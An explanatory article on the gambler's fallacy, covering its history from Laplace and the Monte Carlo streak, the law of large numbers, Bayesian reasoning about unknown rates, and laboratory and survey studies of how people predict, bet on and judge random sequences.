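# The gambler's fallacy and the misjudging of random sequences by people and machines

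## What is the gambler's fallacy, and when is expecting a reversal a mistake?

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that, in a series of independent chance events, a streak of one outcome makes the other outcome more likely next. For example, someone commits it by thinking tails is "due" after a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. It is also called the Monte Carlo fallacy or the maturity of chances. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades in laboratories, casinos and lotteries, and computer scientists have begun to test language models for it.

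Two events are independent when learning the outcome of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. In an independent sequence this holds throughout, so that no outcome changes the probability of any other:

P(next outcome, given all earlier outcomes) = P(next outcome)

Coin flips and roulette spins also have a rate, the fixed probability of a given outcome on each trial. The rate of heads is 0.5 for a fair coin, and the rate of red is 18/37, or about 0.486, on a single-zero roulette wheel.

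A streak is several identical outcomes in a row (much of the literature calls it a run). The alternation rate is the share of outcomes that differ from the one before. In the series HHTHTTTH, four of the seven outcomes after the first differ from the one before, so the alternation rate is 4/7. For a fair coin, the rate is 0.5 on average. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the average is 2p(1−p), which is lower than 0.5 whenever the coin favours one side.

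Fair coins produce long streaks more often than most people expect. The chance that five particular flips all match is only 1/16, but 100 flips contain 96 places where a streak of five could start. Each flip is equally likely to extend the current streak or start a new one. From this, Steven Tijms calculates in *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler’s Fallacy*, published in Chance, that 100 flips have a 97.2% probability of containing at least one streak of five or more and a 54.2% probability of containing at least one of seven or more.

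Sundali and Croson (2006), in *Biases in casino betting*, define the fallacy as an "(incorrect) belief in negative autocorrelation of a non-autocorrelated random sequence". Negative autocorrelation is a tendency for each outcome to differ from those just before it. By this definition, a person who expects reversals is mistaken only if the sequence lacks that tendency.

### Monte Carlo and the lottery of France

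The best-known example comes from the Monte Carlo casino. On 18 August 1913, according to Mind Hacks' *what gambling monkeys teach us about human rationality* (2015), a roulette ball fell on black 26 times in a row, and gamblers lost millions by betting on red as the streak grew. The University of Colorado Boulder adds that gamblers began betting heavily on red after about 15 blacks. Both are modern retellings, and neither cites a record from 1913 for the story.

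Printed records of roulette existed in that period, but they may not be reliable. In the 1890s the statistician Karl Pearson used *Le Monaco*, a weekly paper that listed results from the casino's tables. A *Daily Mail* contributor described a similar journal in a 1927 piece, *MONACO MATHEMATICS*, and counted 4,510 spins of one table in a week, of which 2,201 were black, 2,197 red and 112 zero. Pearson found the balance of red and black in *Le Monaco* unremarkable, at 50.15% red, but thought other features of the results were wildly improbable. *The life and work of Major Percy Alexander MacMahon* (2016) reports that Pearson wrote that nobody should have expected one fortnight's results even if the wheels had been turning since the beginning of geological time. Mathigon's *Casino Mathematics* suggests that journalists simply invented the numbers.

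The 1913 streak is at least mathematically possible. On a fair wheel with one zero, a streak of 26 or more spins of the same colour should begin about once in 133 million spins. At 4,510 spins a week, one table would produce such a streak about once every 570 years, and ten tables about once every 57 years. The story illustrates the fallacy, but it is weak evidence about how gamblers behave.

The error is much older. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who built much of early probability theory, described it in a chapter on illusions in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. When a number in the lottery of France had not come up for a long time, he wrote, the crowd was "eager to cover it with stakes". Each draw took five numbers out of ninety, so every number had a 1 in 18 chance at every draw, whatever its history. The probability that a given number misses 50 draws in a row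 is (17/18)^50, or about 0.057, so at any time an average of about five of the ninety numbers have not come up in the last 50 draws.

Miller and Gelman (2018), in *Laplace's theories of cognitive illusions, heuristics, and biases*, call this the first published account of the fallacy they have seen. They date the full chapter to the essay's fourth edition, published in 1819. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert had already committed the error in print in 1761, when he argued that tails is more likely than heads after three heads in a row because four heads in a row is improbable at the outset.

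Laplace explained the error in this kind of argument. Ten heads in a row is improbable, with a chance of 1/1,024 for a fair coin, but nine heads followed by a tail has the same chance. After nine heads, only those two series remain possible, and they are equally likely. According to Laplace, the gambler thinks back to the start of the series and finds ten heads as surprising as it would have been then, although nine of the tosses have already happened.

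### Why the law of large numbers needs no correction

Under the law of large numbers, the share of heads in a series of fair flips tends towards 0.5 as the series grows. People who expect a reversal can appeal to this law, but it does not require tails to catch up when heads are ahead. A surplus of heads can remain while becoming a smaller fraction of all the flips.

Suppose a fair coin lands heads on its first 10 flips. Heads and tails are still equally likely on each later flip, so the expected number of each in the remaining flips is the same.

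| Total flips | Expected heads | Expected tails | Expected surplus of heads | Expected share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 10 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 505 | 495 | 10 | 50.5% |
| 100,000 | 50,005 | 49,995 | 10 | 50.005% |

If a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, the expected share of heads after 990 more flips is 50.5%, but heads are still expected to outnumber tails by 10. The share falls toward 50% because the same surplus is spread over more flips, not because extra tails cancel it.

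These are averages, and the actual surplus of heads rises and falls. At the thousandth flip, tails have about a 39% chance of being level or ahead, and heads have about a 49% chance of leading by more than 10. When heads lead by 10, the lead is equally likely to grow to 20 first or shrink to zero first.

Tijms points out in Chance that the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails tends to widen as the flips go on. The gap averages about 8 after 100 flips and about 80 after 10,000. But as a fraction of the flips, it shrinks from about 8% to 0.8%, and the law of large numbers concerns only that fraction.

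The share of heads also approaches 50% slowly. Tijms calculates that after 100 flips it lies between 48% and 52% only 38.3% of the time, and that it takes about 2,500 flips to be 95% sure of landing in that range. Someone who expects balance within a few dozen flips is relying on what psychologists call the law of small numbers, the mistaken belief that even short samples must closely match the underlying probability.

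### Coins, cards and unknown rates

Whether a reversal is more likely depends on the process that produces the outcomes. After five identical outcomes, the probability of a sixth is 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, about 0.45 for the colour of cards drawn without replacement from a full deck, and about 0.86 for a coin whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Past flips of a fair coin don't help predict the next one, because the chance of heads is already known and the flips are independent. The same is true of spins of a sound roulette wheel. Oscar Sheynin's *Theory of Probability* (2018) quotes a French remark that the wheel has neither conscience nor memory.

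Expecting a reversal is correct, however, when cards are dealt from a deck and not put back. A full deck has 26 red cards and 26 black ones. If the first five cards dealt are red, 21 of the remaining 47 are red, so the probability that the next card is red is 21/47, or about 0.447, and the probability that it is black is 26/47, or about 0.553. Sundali and Croson chose roulette for their casino study partly because earlier cards affect later ones in blackjack and baccarat.

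The size of the effect depends on how much of the supply the draws have used up. If the dealer shuffles eight decks together, five reds leave 203 reds among 411 cards, and the probability of red is 0.494. With an unlimited supply, it would stay at 0.5. Laplace used this contrast to explain a mistake he had seen among expectant fathers. Men who badly wanted a son grew anxious when they heard that other people had had boys, because they thought boys and girls had to balance by the end of the month. He argued that they were treating births as draws from an urn with a limited number of balls. He added that a marked excess of boys might, if anything, point to some general cause that favoured boys, which would make the next birth more likely to be a boy.

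That last remark leads to the case of an unknown rate. If nobody knows how a coin is weighted, each flip carries information about the weighting, and a streak of heads is evidence that the coin favours heads. The flips are still independent, in the sense that the coin's true rate never changes. What changes is the observer's estimate of that rate. Laplace's rule of succession gives the estimate for an observer who starts out regarding every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k successes in n trials, the probability of a success on the next trial is

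(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule comes from averaging all possible rates of heads p, with each rate weighted by how well it accounts for the results so far. After k heads in n flips, the weight is proportional to p^k(1−p)^(n−k). The average is 1/2 before any flips, 6/7 after five heads in five flips, and 11/12 after ten heads in ten.

Few people regard every rate of heads as equally likely for a coin out of someone's pocket, so the rule's predictions are usually too extreme for real coins. But even a much weaker suspicion of bias makes another head more likely than a tail after a run of heads. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a coin has two heads, and that otherwise it is fair. After ten heads in a row, the probability that it has two heads is about 0.51, and the probability of another head is about 0.75. As long as the flips are independent and the observer had no prior reason to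 favour either side, uncertainty about the rate can only raise the probability that the run continues, so it never makes a reversal the better bet.

Laplace worked through a small version with an urn of four balls, some white and some black, in unknown proportions. If the three possible mixtures are equally likely at first, drawing a white ball and putting it back raises the chance of white on the next draw from 1/2 to 7/12. He also noticed that the chance of the next four draws all being black is now 29/384, or about 0.076, which is higher than the 1/16 (0.0625) for an urn known to be evenly split. The white ball makes a mostly black urn less likely but doesn't rule it out, and such an urn produces black streaks easily.

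Expecting a streak to continue can also be a mistake. Some players of the French lottery bet on the numbers that had come up most often. Laplace checked several of those numbers and found that chance could explain how often they had come up. The players' reasoning resembles the hot-hand belief that a streak of successes makes another success more likely.

### What people choose and what they believe

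Researchers can observe choices more easily than beliefs. In early laboratory experiments, people guessed which of two coloured lights would come on next, and after a string of one colour they were more likely to guess the other. Psychologists called this negative recency, a term for any tendency to predict or choose the outcome that has been rare lately, whether or not it is a mistake. Positive recency is the tendency to predict or choose the outcome that has been common lately. Some papers, such as *Belief revision in quantum decision theory* (2008), use "negative recency" as another name for the gambler's fallacy, but each can occur without the other. A card player who bets on black after five reds have been dealt from a full deck shows negative recency but is right, because more black cards than red remain. A roulette player can commit the fallacy by believing that black is due, yet place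 no bet that would show negative recency.

Someone who guesses tails after a fair coin lands heads three times may not think tails is more likely. Either guess has the same chance of being right, so they may switch just because they are bored. Similarly, preferring black to red doesn't increase a roulette player's average loss. Sundali and Croson note that almost all bets on an American wheel, which has two zeros, have the same expected loss of 5.26%. The fallacy costs such a player money only if it encourages them to make larger bets or more bets.

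Boredom does not seem to be the whole explanation. Sundali and Croson cite experiments by Gal and Baron in which participants, asked how they would best maximise their earnings, gave reasons based on the gambler's fallacy. But other motives may also play a part. In *Losses and External Outcomes Interact to Produce the Gambler’s Fallacy*, Mossbridge, Roney and Suzuki (2017) found that a streak led people to guess a reversal when it coincided with a series of failed guesses, but not by itself. Someone who fails throughout a streak of heads has been guessing tails all along. One more guess of tails could come from a belief about the coin, but also from stubbornness or a feeling that their own luck must turn.

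Asking for a probability avoids some of this ambiguity. A person who puts the chance of heads at 0.49 and a person who puts it at 0.2 will both say "tails" when they have to choose, although the second person's error is much larger. In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) found that people who judged a random device with a known rate of 0.5 tended to expect a reversal, and that this tendency was stronger when they chose between two outcomes than when they gave a numerical rating. The most direct test of the fallacy is therefore whether the probability people give to the next outcome depends on past outcomes when it should not.

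Researchers can apply the same test to machines. A sequence predictor is a system that uses the items so far to give a probability to each possible next item. A language model is a sequence predictor trained on text, and its items are tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes by repeatedly drawing a token from its probabilities and adding it to the text. It can also adjust to patterns in its input without changing its weights, the internal numbers set during training. Researchers call this in-context learning. Temperature is a setting, T, that spreads out or sharpens the probabilities before each draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. If a model gives tails a probability of 0.6 and heads 0.4, it will write tails 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 69% at 0.5 and about 55% at 2. The flips a model writes can therefore show a stronger or weaker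 lean than its probabilities before the temperature adjustment.

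## How strongly do people predict reversals in the laboratory?

Psychologists began measuring negative recency closely in the 1950s, in probability-learning experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant guesses which of two lights will come on next, sees the answer and guesses again, often for several hundred trials. The experimenter decides how often each light comes on but usually does not explain to participants how the lights are chosen.

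In a 1951 experiment by M. E. Jarvik, people guessed which of two symbols would come next. They tended to guess the symbol that had just appeared, but this tendency weakened after two in a row, and as streaks grew longer, they increasingly guessed the other symbol. Simple conditioning theories implied instead that each appearance of a symbol would strengthen the habit of guessing it, so a streak should lead people to guess a repeat.

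### How the tendency changes over hundreds of guesses

Anderson (1960), in *Effect of First-Order Conditional Probability in a Two-Choice Learning Situation*, followed this effect over 500 trials. Psychology students sat in booths facing two lights. Every five seconds a tone sounded, and each student had two seconds to press a key for the light they expected. For 40 of the students the order was random, and each light matched the one before it on half the trials. The table shows how often these students guessed that the last light would repeat.

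| Trials | After any light | After two or more alike | After three or more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 55% | 51% | 43% |
| 51–100 | 59% | 61% | 54% |
| 101–200 | 61% | 67% | 67% |
| 201–300 | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| 401–500 | 60% | 62% | 62% |

In the first 50 trials, students who had just seen the same light at least three times in a row guessed a reversal 57% of the time. The effect then faded, although it lasted longer for longer streaks. Between trials 201 and 300, students still guessed a repeat less often after streaks of four or more, about 55% of the time. By the last 100 trials, the length of the streak hardly mattered, but students guessed a repeat about 60% of the time even though the two lights were equally likely.

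Other long experiments had similar results. Edwards and Derks found that the effects of recent outcomes disappeared in experiments with 1,000 or more trials. Witte found in 1964 that negative recency could last through several days of sessions, including 900 trials, before it diminished.

Since the tendency is strongest at the start, people probably bring it with them to the laboratory. Anderson pooled the first two guesses of 604 people and found that, on the second guess, 57% predicted the light that had not just come on. In *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017) later showed people 200 fair outcomes in chunks of 100, 10 or 5 to test whether experience of chance could explain the belief.

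These early guesses are weak evidence of the gambler's fallacy, because the students did not know that the lights were independent. Anderson's instructions said that they should be able to do considerably better than guessing, which gave them a reason to look for patterns. Earlier patterns also affected their later guesses. Some groups spent 300 trials with lights that repeated 60% to 90% of the time and then moved to random lights without warning. After 100 random trials, they still guessed a repeat about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for groups that had started with lights that mostly alternated.

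### Streaks and failed guesses

In these experiments, people see a streak while also learning whether their own guesses are right. Mossbridge and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the streak from the effect of this feedback in three online experiments with dice and a new analysis of an older experiment with coins. In the dice experiments, participants saw pictures of paired dice and guessed whether the next pair would add up to an odd or an even number. In some conditions, the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance to include a streak of four odd or four even sums, and then looked at the guess immediately after it. In the coin experiment, an experimenter flipped a coin in front of a room of people but called out a prearranged series, which included four heads or four tails in a row.

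The researchers sorted participants into three groups: those who had guessed wrong at least twice in a row during the streak, those who had guessed right at least twice in a row, and those with mixed results. The table shows how many in each group then predicted a reversal. The dice counts are calculated from the test statistics that Mossbridge and colleagues report.

| Streak of four | Failed guesses | Mixed results | Successful guesses | Everyone |
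|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sums, experiment 1 | 32 of 36 | 12 of 25 | 3 of 11 | 47 of 72 (65%) |
| Odd sums, experiment 1 | 37 of 41 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 6 | 55 of 72 (76%) |
| Even sums, experiment 3 | 42 of 45 | 14 of 28 | 5 of 13 | 61 of 86 (71%) |
| Odd sums, experiment 3 | 39 of 46 | 15 of 29 | 3 of 9 | 57 of 84 (68%) |
| Heads or tails | 38 of 46 | 22 of 36 | 4 of 10 | 64 of 92 (70%) |

Between 83% and 93% of people whose guesses had failed predicted a reversal, compared with 48% to 61% of those with mixed results. The conclusion that a streak does not produce the fallacy by itself is based on this gap.

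But the people with failed guesses had been predicting a reversal all along, and most of them did so again. Counting everyone avoids this problem, and 65% to 76% of all participants predicted a reversal after the streak. Without a streak, the dice participants predicted a change about half the time. The streak therefore seems to have influenced at least some people.

Other conditions test more fairly whether failure matters. In these, the software chose each picture based on the participant's guess, so that everyone failed four times in a row in one condition and succeeded four times in a row in the other. People who kept making the same guess saw a streak in either condition. Across two experiments, 77 of 102 such people (75%) predicted a reversal after failures, compared with 44 of 80 (55%) after successes.

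Failure may have made people expect a reversal, but a habit of repeating the same guess would also produce such a gap, because repeating a failed guess means predicting a reversal, while repeating a successful one means predicting that the streak will continue. Anderson's counts show the same gap after a single light, before any streak could form. On the second trial, 67% of the people whose first guess had failed predicted a reversal, compared with 46% of those whose first guess had succeeded.

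### Making mistaken beliefs costly

A more basic limitation of guesses about a fair coin is that either guess is equally likely to be right, so people can follow the fallacy, a habit or a whim without being wrong more often.

Predicting a reversal can lower accuracy when the two outcomes are not equally likely. In an experiment Nicks published in 1959, one of two lights came on about 70% of the time. Participants guessed the rarer light more often as streaks of the common light grew longer, although each such guess had only about a 30% chance of being right. But they did not know the rate or that the order was random, so they may have been looking for a pattern.

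Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2018), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, dealt with both problems. They told participants that the coin was fair and asked questions on which a mistaken belief would lower expected winnings. In their first experiment, they asked 104 customers of a Pittsburgh food court 54 questions. In the second, they asked 308 students at Berkeley 88 questions.

The questions concerned a million sets of ten coin flips that a computer had already simulated. For example, the students considered all the sets that began with five heads and estimated the percentage in which the next flip was also heads. Other versions of the question concerned tails, but the results below combine the two and describe both as heads. The students also answered questions about a million sets of a thousand flips and a million sets of a million flips.

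In both experiments participants received a fixed payment and earned lottery tickets for accurate answers. The food-court customers had an average chance of about 8% of winning $50. For the students, the appendices that begin with *Appendix A* (2010) give the formula:

tickets = 100 × [1 − (estimated share − actual share)²]

Each ticket added 0.05 percentage points to the student's chance of winning a prize for that question, up to 5%. The value of each prize in dollars equaled the number of prizes the student won, so a student who won three prizes was paid $3 for each.

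These incentives were weak. A student who answered 35% when the truth was 50% still earned 97.75 tickets, so the error lowered the chance of a prize only from 5% to about 4.9%. On average, students earned $2.81 from each group of ten questions about streaks, and would have earned $2.86 by always answering 50%.

### What probabilities do people state?

For sets of ten flips, the students' average estimate for the first flip was 50% heads. It fell to 45% after one head, 41% after two, 38% after five and 35% after nine. The averages were similar for sets of a thousand or a million flips, at 44% after one head and 37% or 38% after nine.

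The food-court customers' average estimate fell from 46% after one head to 32% after nine, but some had misunderstood the question. Many answered 10% at some point, and the average estimate for the first flip was only 44%. Among the 69 people who never answered 10%, the average fell from 48% after one head to 37% after nine.

Most of the bias came from a minority of large errors. The median student answered 50% after every length of streak, and 44% of the students gave the correct 50% every time. Among the other students, the average answer after nine heads was about 23%. In Pittsburgh, 69 people never answered 10%, and 28% of them were correct every time.

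The errors were also heavily skewed towards reversals. Of the 171 students who sometimes departed from 50%, none stayed at or above it throughout. Two thirds of them, or about 37% of all the students, never went above it, which shows a consistent bias towards reversals. The other third, or 19% of all the students, gave answers on both sides of 50%.

Benjamin and colleagues judged the gambler's fallacy to be weaker than earlier work had suggested. They compared their results with Rapoport and Budescu's estimate that people put the chance of another head at only 30% after three heads in a row. The new results also count against the idea that the fallacy requires failed guesses. When asked about streaks, many participants believed that a reversal was more likely, even though they had no sequence to guess and received no feedback.

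### Bets, guesses and probabilities compared

Each student also made ten bets. In each, the student saw the first few flips of a set and then bet on heads or tails for the next one. The two bets always paid different numbers of tickets, such as 45 for tails and 55 for heads. Anyone who knows that the coin is fair should choose the larger payoff. Betting on tails for 45 tickets makes sense only for someone who thinks that the probability of tails, p, is above 0.55, because only then does 45p exceed 55(1 − p). When the payoffs are 49 and 51, the threshold is 0.51.

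The students bet on heads 62% of the time when the past flips included three more tails than heads, and 46% of the time when they included three more heads than tails. After allowing for the payoffs, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that each increase of one in the number of tails minus heads made a bet on heads 3.0 percentage points more likely, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Among the food-court customers, the estimate was only 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.8, so it cannot be distinguished from zero. The Pittsburgh bets also had a design flaw, because people bet on which of two patterns was more frequent among the million sets. Anyone who thought one pattern was even slightly more frequent should have bet on it whatever the payoffs.

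A mistaken bet costs money, unlike a mistaken guess, but bets also reflect carelessness. Even when heads and tails had come up equally often, students took the smaller payoff about 30% of the time when choosing between 49 and 51 tickets, and about 20% of the time when choosing between 45 and 55. Mistakes cost little here too, as students earned an average of $0.77 from all ten bets, compared with the $0.83 they could have expected from always choosing the larger payoff.

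A forced guess shows only which outcome someone picked, and people who think both outcomes are equally likely must still pick one. This may help explain why around 70% of participants in the dice and coin experiments predicted a reversal, although the median student at Berkeley stated a probability of 50%. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different people and tasks, but Rao and Hastie also found a stronger expectation of reversals in choices than in numerical ratings. A bet shows whether a belief is strong enough to outweigh a difference in payoff. A stated probability gives the size of the belief, which is also hard to infer from the random-looking sequences that people write out or pick.

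The probabilities people state depend on how a question divides up the possible outcomes. The chance of exactly five heads in ten flips is about 25%. The food-court customers put it at 39% when asked only about that outcome, but at 20% when they had to divide 100% among all eleven possible totals. The exact figures people give after a streak may therefore be unreliable. The steady fall in those figures as the streak grows is better evidence, because the wording of the question stayed the same.

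### Beliefs that do not fit together

A person could be wrong about coins but still have a consistent theory of them. For example, someone might believe that each flip tends to differ from the one before and reason correctly from that belief. Benjamin and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing answers about sequences with answers about totals.

After nine heads, participants thought another head was about half as frequent as a tail, so in their view nine heads followed by a tail was about twice as common as ten heads in a row. But in a set of ten flips with exactly nine heads, the tail can fall in any of ten positions. Someone who expects reversals should think the other nine orders at least as common as the one with the tail at the end, since they break up the streak sooner. A total of nine heads should therefore seem at least 20 times as common as a total of ten, while the true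 ratio is 10. When Benjamin and colleagues asked about the totals directly, the average answers put nine heads at only 2.3 times as common as ten in Pittsburgh and 1.6 times at Berkeley.

The way the questions divided the outcomes probably lowered these ratios. Benjamin and colleagues argue that people's beliefs about totals in ten flips are roughly accurate once this effect is removed. But even an accurate ratio of 10 would conflict with the ratio of 20 or more implied by the same people's answers about streaks.

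The students also greatly overestimated the chance of lopsided totals in long sequences, which seems to conflict with expecting short ones to balance. They put the probability of between 451 and 549 heads in a thousand flips at 41%, but it is 99.8%.

Uncertainty about the coin could in principle reconcile these answers. Suppose people think each set comes from a coin with its own unknown bias, and flips of any one coin tend to alternate. They would then expect reversals after streaks but also lopsided totals, because some coins would favour heads and others tails.

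To test this explanation, Benjamin and colleagues asked about flips from randomly chosen places in a set. If several of those flips are heads, the set probably contains more heads than average, so another randomly chosen flip should be more likely to be heads. The researchers proved that under this theory the probability must rise with every head found. But for sets of ten flips, the students' average estimate fell from 46% after one head to 41% after two and 37% after five, almost the same as their estimates after heads in a row.

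A falling probability could make some sense for a set of ten flips. If every set had to contain exactly five heads, finding one would lower the chance of another to 4/9. But in a set of a million flips with exactly half heads, finding five heads would lower the chance of a sixth only to 49.9998%. The students put it at about 40%. They seem to have expected balance in any small group of flips, even when the flips came from distant parts of the set.

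The Pittsburgh bets also suggest that people may not treat alternation as a property of the whole sequence. If neighbouring flips tended to differ, later flips would predict earlier ones as well as earlier flips predict later ones. But when participants saw the later flips and bet on an earlier one, those flips had no detectable effect on their bets. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between bets on earlier flips and bets on later flips was not statistically significant.

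Benjamin and colleagues conclude that no single consistent theory of how the coin behaves, even a mistaken one, can account for all of these answers. Most economic models of mistaken beliefs assume that people have such a theory and reason correctly from it. Those models fit the answers about streaks fairly well, but they cannot also predict the same people's answers about totals.

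## What do people think a random sequence looks like?

Psychologists study people's ideas of chance by asking them to guess, bet on or give probabilities for the next outcome. They also use two tasks that involve whole sequences. In production tasks, people invent a series of coin flips. In judgement tasks, they rate how random complete sequences look, or choose the most random one.

Making up a series of coin flips draws on memory, attention and habit as well as ideas about chance. Someone might recognise a random sequence without being able to produce one, just as many people can recognise a scene they could not draw. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, therefore treat judgement tasks as the better guide to what people think randomness is.

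### Too much alternation, too few long streaks

Falk and Konold collected results from studies published between 1960 and 1994. People who made up sequences or grids of two symbols had average alternation rates between 0.56 and 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. In judgement tasks, the alternation rate people found most random was between 0.57 and 0.65 in all but one study, which put it between 0.7 and 0.8. Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar (1991), in *The perception of randomness*, likewise concluded that people see streaks in random series and expect more alternation than there is.

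Falk reported an experiment in 1975 in which 219 people rated how random sequences of 21 symbols looked, on a scale from 1 to 20. The sequences had alternation rates (the share of symbols that differ from the one before) from 0.1 to 1, and the ratings peaked at 0.6. A fair coin is as likely to produce a rate of 0.7 as a rate of 0.3, but people rated the sequences with the higher rate as more random.

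An alternation rate of 0.6 is not unusual in a sequence this short, since a fair coin reaches or exceeds it about 25% of the time. The mistake is to think 0.6 is more typical of chance than 0.5. In a 1962 study, Alberoni showed people a series of 49 symbols with a much higher alternation rate, 0.81, and all of them judged it random. A fair coin alternates that often in only about one in 130,000 series of that length. Falk and Konold suspect that Alberoni wrote the series himself as a good example of randomness.

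More alternation means fewer long streaks. A hundred flips of a fair coin contain an average of about 3.0 streaks of five or more. If each flip instead had a 0.6 chance of differing from the one before, the average would be about 1.5.

Some later production studies found much less alternation. *LT^2C^2* (2013) reports an average rate of only 0.51 in its experiment. The participants still produced some longer patterns more often than others, and they may have offset excess alternation with blocks of repeats.

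Memory may explain part of the bias in invented sequences. Kareev suggested in 1992 that people try to balance heads and tails within the few flips they can remember, so they alternate more when they remember fewer flips. But other researchers found that distraction makes people's sequences more random, perhaps because it stops them from keeping track of earlier choices. Neither idea easily explains the bias in judgement tasks in which people can see several whole sequences at once.

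### Why eight heads look less random than a mixture

A fair coin is as likely to produce HTHHTHTT as HHHHHHHH, since each has a probability of (1/2)^8, or 1/256. Yet people call only the first sequence random, and most who compare two such sequences also say the mixed one is more likely.

People might be comparing kinds of sequence, since 70 of the 256 possible sequences of eight coin flips have four heads and only one has eight, but this explanation does not work in general. *Subjective randomness as statistical inference* (Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, 2018) compares four heads in a row with a jumbled series of 15 heads and 8 tails. The chance of four heads in four flips is 0.0625, and the chance of exactly 15 heads in 23 flips is about 0.058. People would presumably still find the jumbled series more random, even though its kind is slightly less likely.

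Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, proposed that people are answering a different question: did a random process produce this sequence, or did a regular one? They measure the randomness of a sequence x by the evidence it provides:

randomness(x) = log P(x | random) − log P(x | regular)

The first term is the same for every sequence of eight fair flips, so the score depends on how likely a regular process is to produce x. By Bayes' rule, the score is the amount that seeing x adds to the log odds that the process was random.

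As a simple example, suppose a coin is either fair or has a rate of heads that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores in natural logs. The last column assumes that both kinds of coin were equally likely at first.

| Sequence | Probability with a fair coin | Probability with an unknown rate | Score | Probability that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTHHTHTT | 1/256 | 1/630 | +0.90 | 71% |
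| HHHHHHHH | 1/256 | 1/9 | −3.35 | 3% |

This is a sensible question, because people often don't know what produced the things they see. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of eight black cars waiting at a traffic light, which might suggest that a foreign dignitary is visiting, whereas eight cars of different colours suggest nothing in particular.

A low score does not by itself mean that the process was regular. If someone initially thinks a fair coin is 1,000 times as likely as one with an unknown rate of heads, then after eight heads in a row they should still think the fair coin is about 35 times as likely. If they are certain the coin is fair, the score should not change their mind at all.

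The account therefore explains why it makes sense to call eight heads in a row non-random. It does not justify calling them less likely than a particular mixed sequence, and Griffiths and colleagues accept that doing so is a mistake. The account also does not explain the gambler's fallacy by itself, because evidence that a coin is biased towards heads is a reason to expect another head.

The table also shows why judging randomness is hard. No sequence of eight flips can favour the fair coin over the coin with an unknown rate by more than about 2.5 to 1, while eight heads favour the unknown rate by about 28 to 1. A coin with an unknown rate might be nearly fair, so it can easily produce mixed sequences too. Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?*, argue that evidence for randomness is inherently weak in this way. After allowing for this, they found that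 people did about as well as they do at other statistical judgements.

### Which patterns count as regular?

A coin with an unknown rate of heads is too simple an alternative. It gives HTHTHTHT and HTHHTHTT the same score because both have four heads, although people see the pattern in the first.

Falk and Konold suggested that people try to encode a sequence in their heads and judge it random when they fail. They scored a sequence's difficulty by splitting it into stretches, counting one point for a stretch of identical outcomes and two for a stretch that alternates, and taking the lowest possible total. HHHHHHHH scores 1, HTHTHTHT scores 2, and HTHHTHTT, which splits into HTH, HTHT and T, scores 5. In a small experiment, ten people took longest to memorise sequences with an alternation rate of 0.7. Average memorising times had a correlation of 0.89 with the randomness ratings from Falk's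 1975 experiment.

Griffiths and colleagues built a similar idea into their measure. In their model, a regular process repeats a simple pattern, such as H or HT. At each flip it continues the pattern with probability δ, and otherwise it tends to switch to another. Longer patterns are rarer, because a pattern of k symbols is weighted by α^k. Falk and Konold's score is a special case of this model. Across ten sequences, the score had a correlation of 0.93 with people's ratings, and the model reached 0.99 after Griffiths and colleagues fitted δ and α to those ratings.

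The two accounts differ on the role of memory. *Perception and identification of random events* (Zhao, Hahn and Osherson, 2014) compared mirror-symmetric grids with grids without that symmetry. People often judged the symmetric grids less random, but had more trouble detecting changes to them. If a pattern looks non-random because it is easy to encode, those changes should have been easier to detect. Griffiths and colleagues avoid this problem because their measure concerns what produced a pattern, not how hard it is to remember.

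They also looked for the sequences people associate with regular processes. Students saw eight flips with one hidden, learned that the process was not random, and guessed the hidden flip. The computer put each guess into the sequence and later hid a different flip. After many rounds, the sequences should reflect what people expect a regular process to produce. HHHHHHHH made up 6.8% of them, about 17 times the share a fair coin would produce. The rarest sequence, HHTTTTHT, made up about 0.01%, although estimates for such rare sequences are imprecise.

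Expectations like these could explain why people prefer an alternation rate above 0.5. In the model that best fitted the students' guesses, a run of repeats was more likely to continue than a run of alternations. Suppose, for example, that regular processes have an average alternation rate of 1/6, with higher rates increasingly rare (in proportion to (1 − a)^4, where a is the rate). Then 21 flips give the strongest evidence for a fair coin when they contain 12 alternations out of a possible 20, a rate of 0.6.

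A model can fit people's judgements well even if their expectations are inaccurate. Griffiths and colleagues cite some independent support for the accuracy of these expectations from a study of small black-and-white grids, in which people judged patterns more random if they were rarer in images of natural scenes. But people can see regularity where there is none. During the Second World War, Londoners thought German rockets were concentrating on particular parts of the city. Clarke showed in 1946 that chance could account for the clusters.

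### What do instructions mean by "random"?

Raymond Nickerson concluded in a 2002 review that, on the whole, experiments seem to show that people are bad at both producing and recognizing random sequences. But he also objected that the instructions often leave "random" undefined, which makes it hard to say what counts as a mistake.

The word "random" can describe a process or a pattern. A fair coin is a random process even when it produces eight heads, and the digits of pi look patternless although a fixed procedure generates them. Someone told to imitate eight coin flips should write HHHHHHHH once in every 256 attempts, on average, while someone told to avoid patterns should never write it. Falk and Konold report that a small minority of participants rate all sequences as equally random, which is correct if the question is how likely each sequence is. Ayton, Hunt and Wright (1989), in *Psychological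 conceptions of randomness*, had already argued that the tasks were logically problematic.

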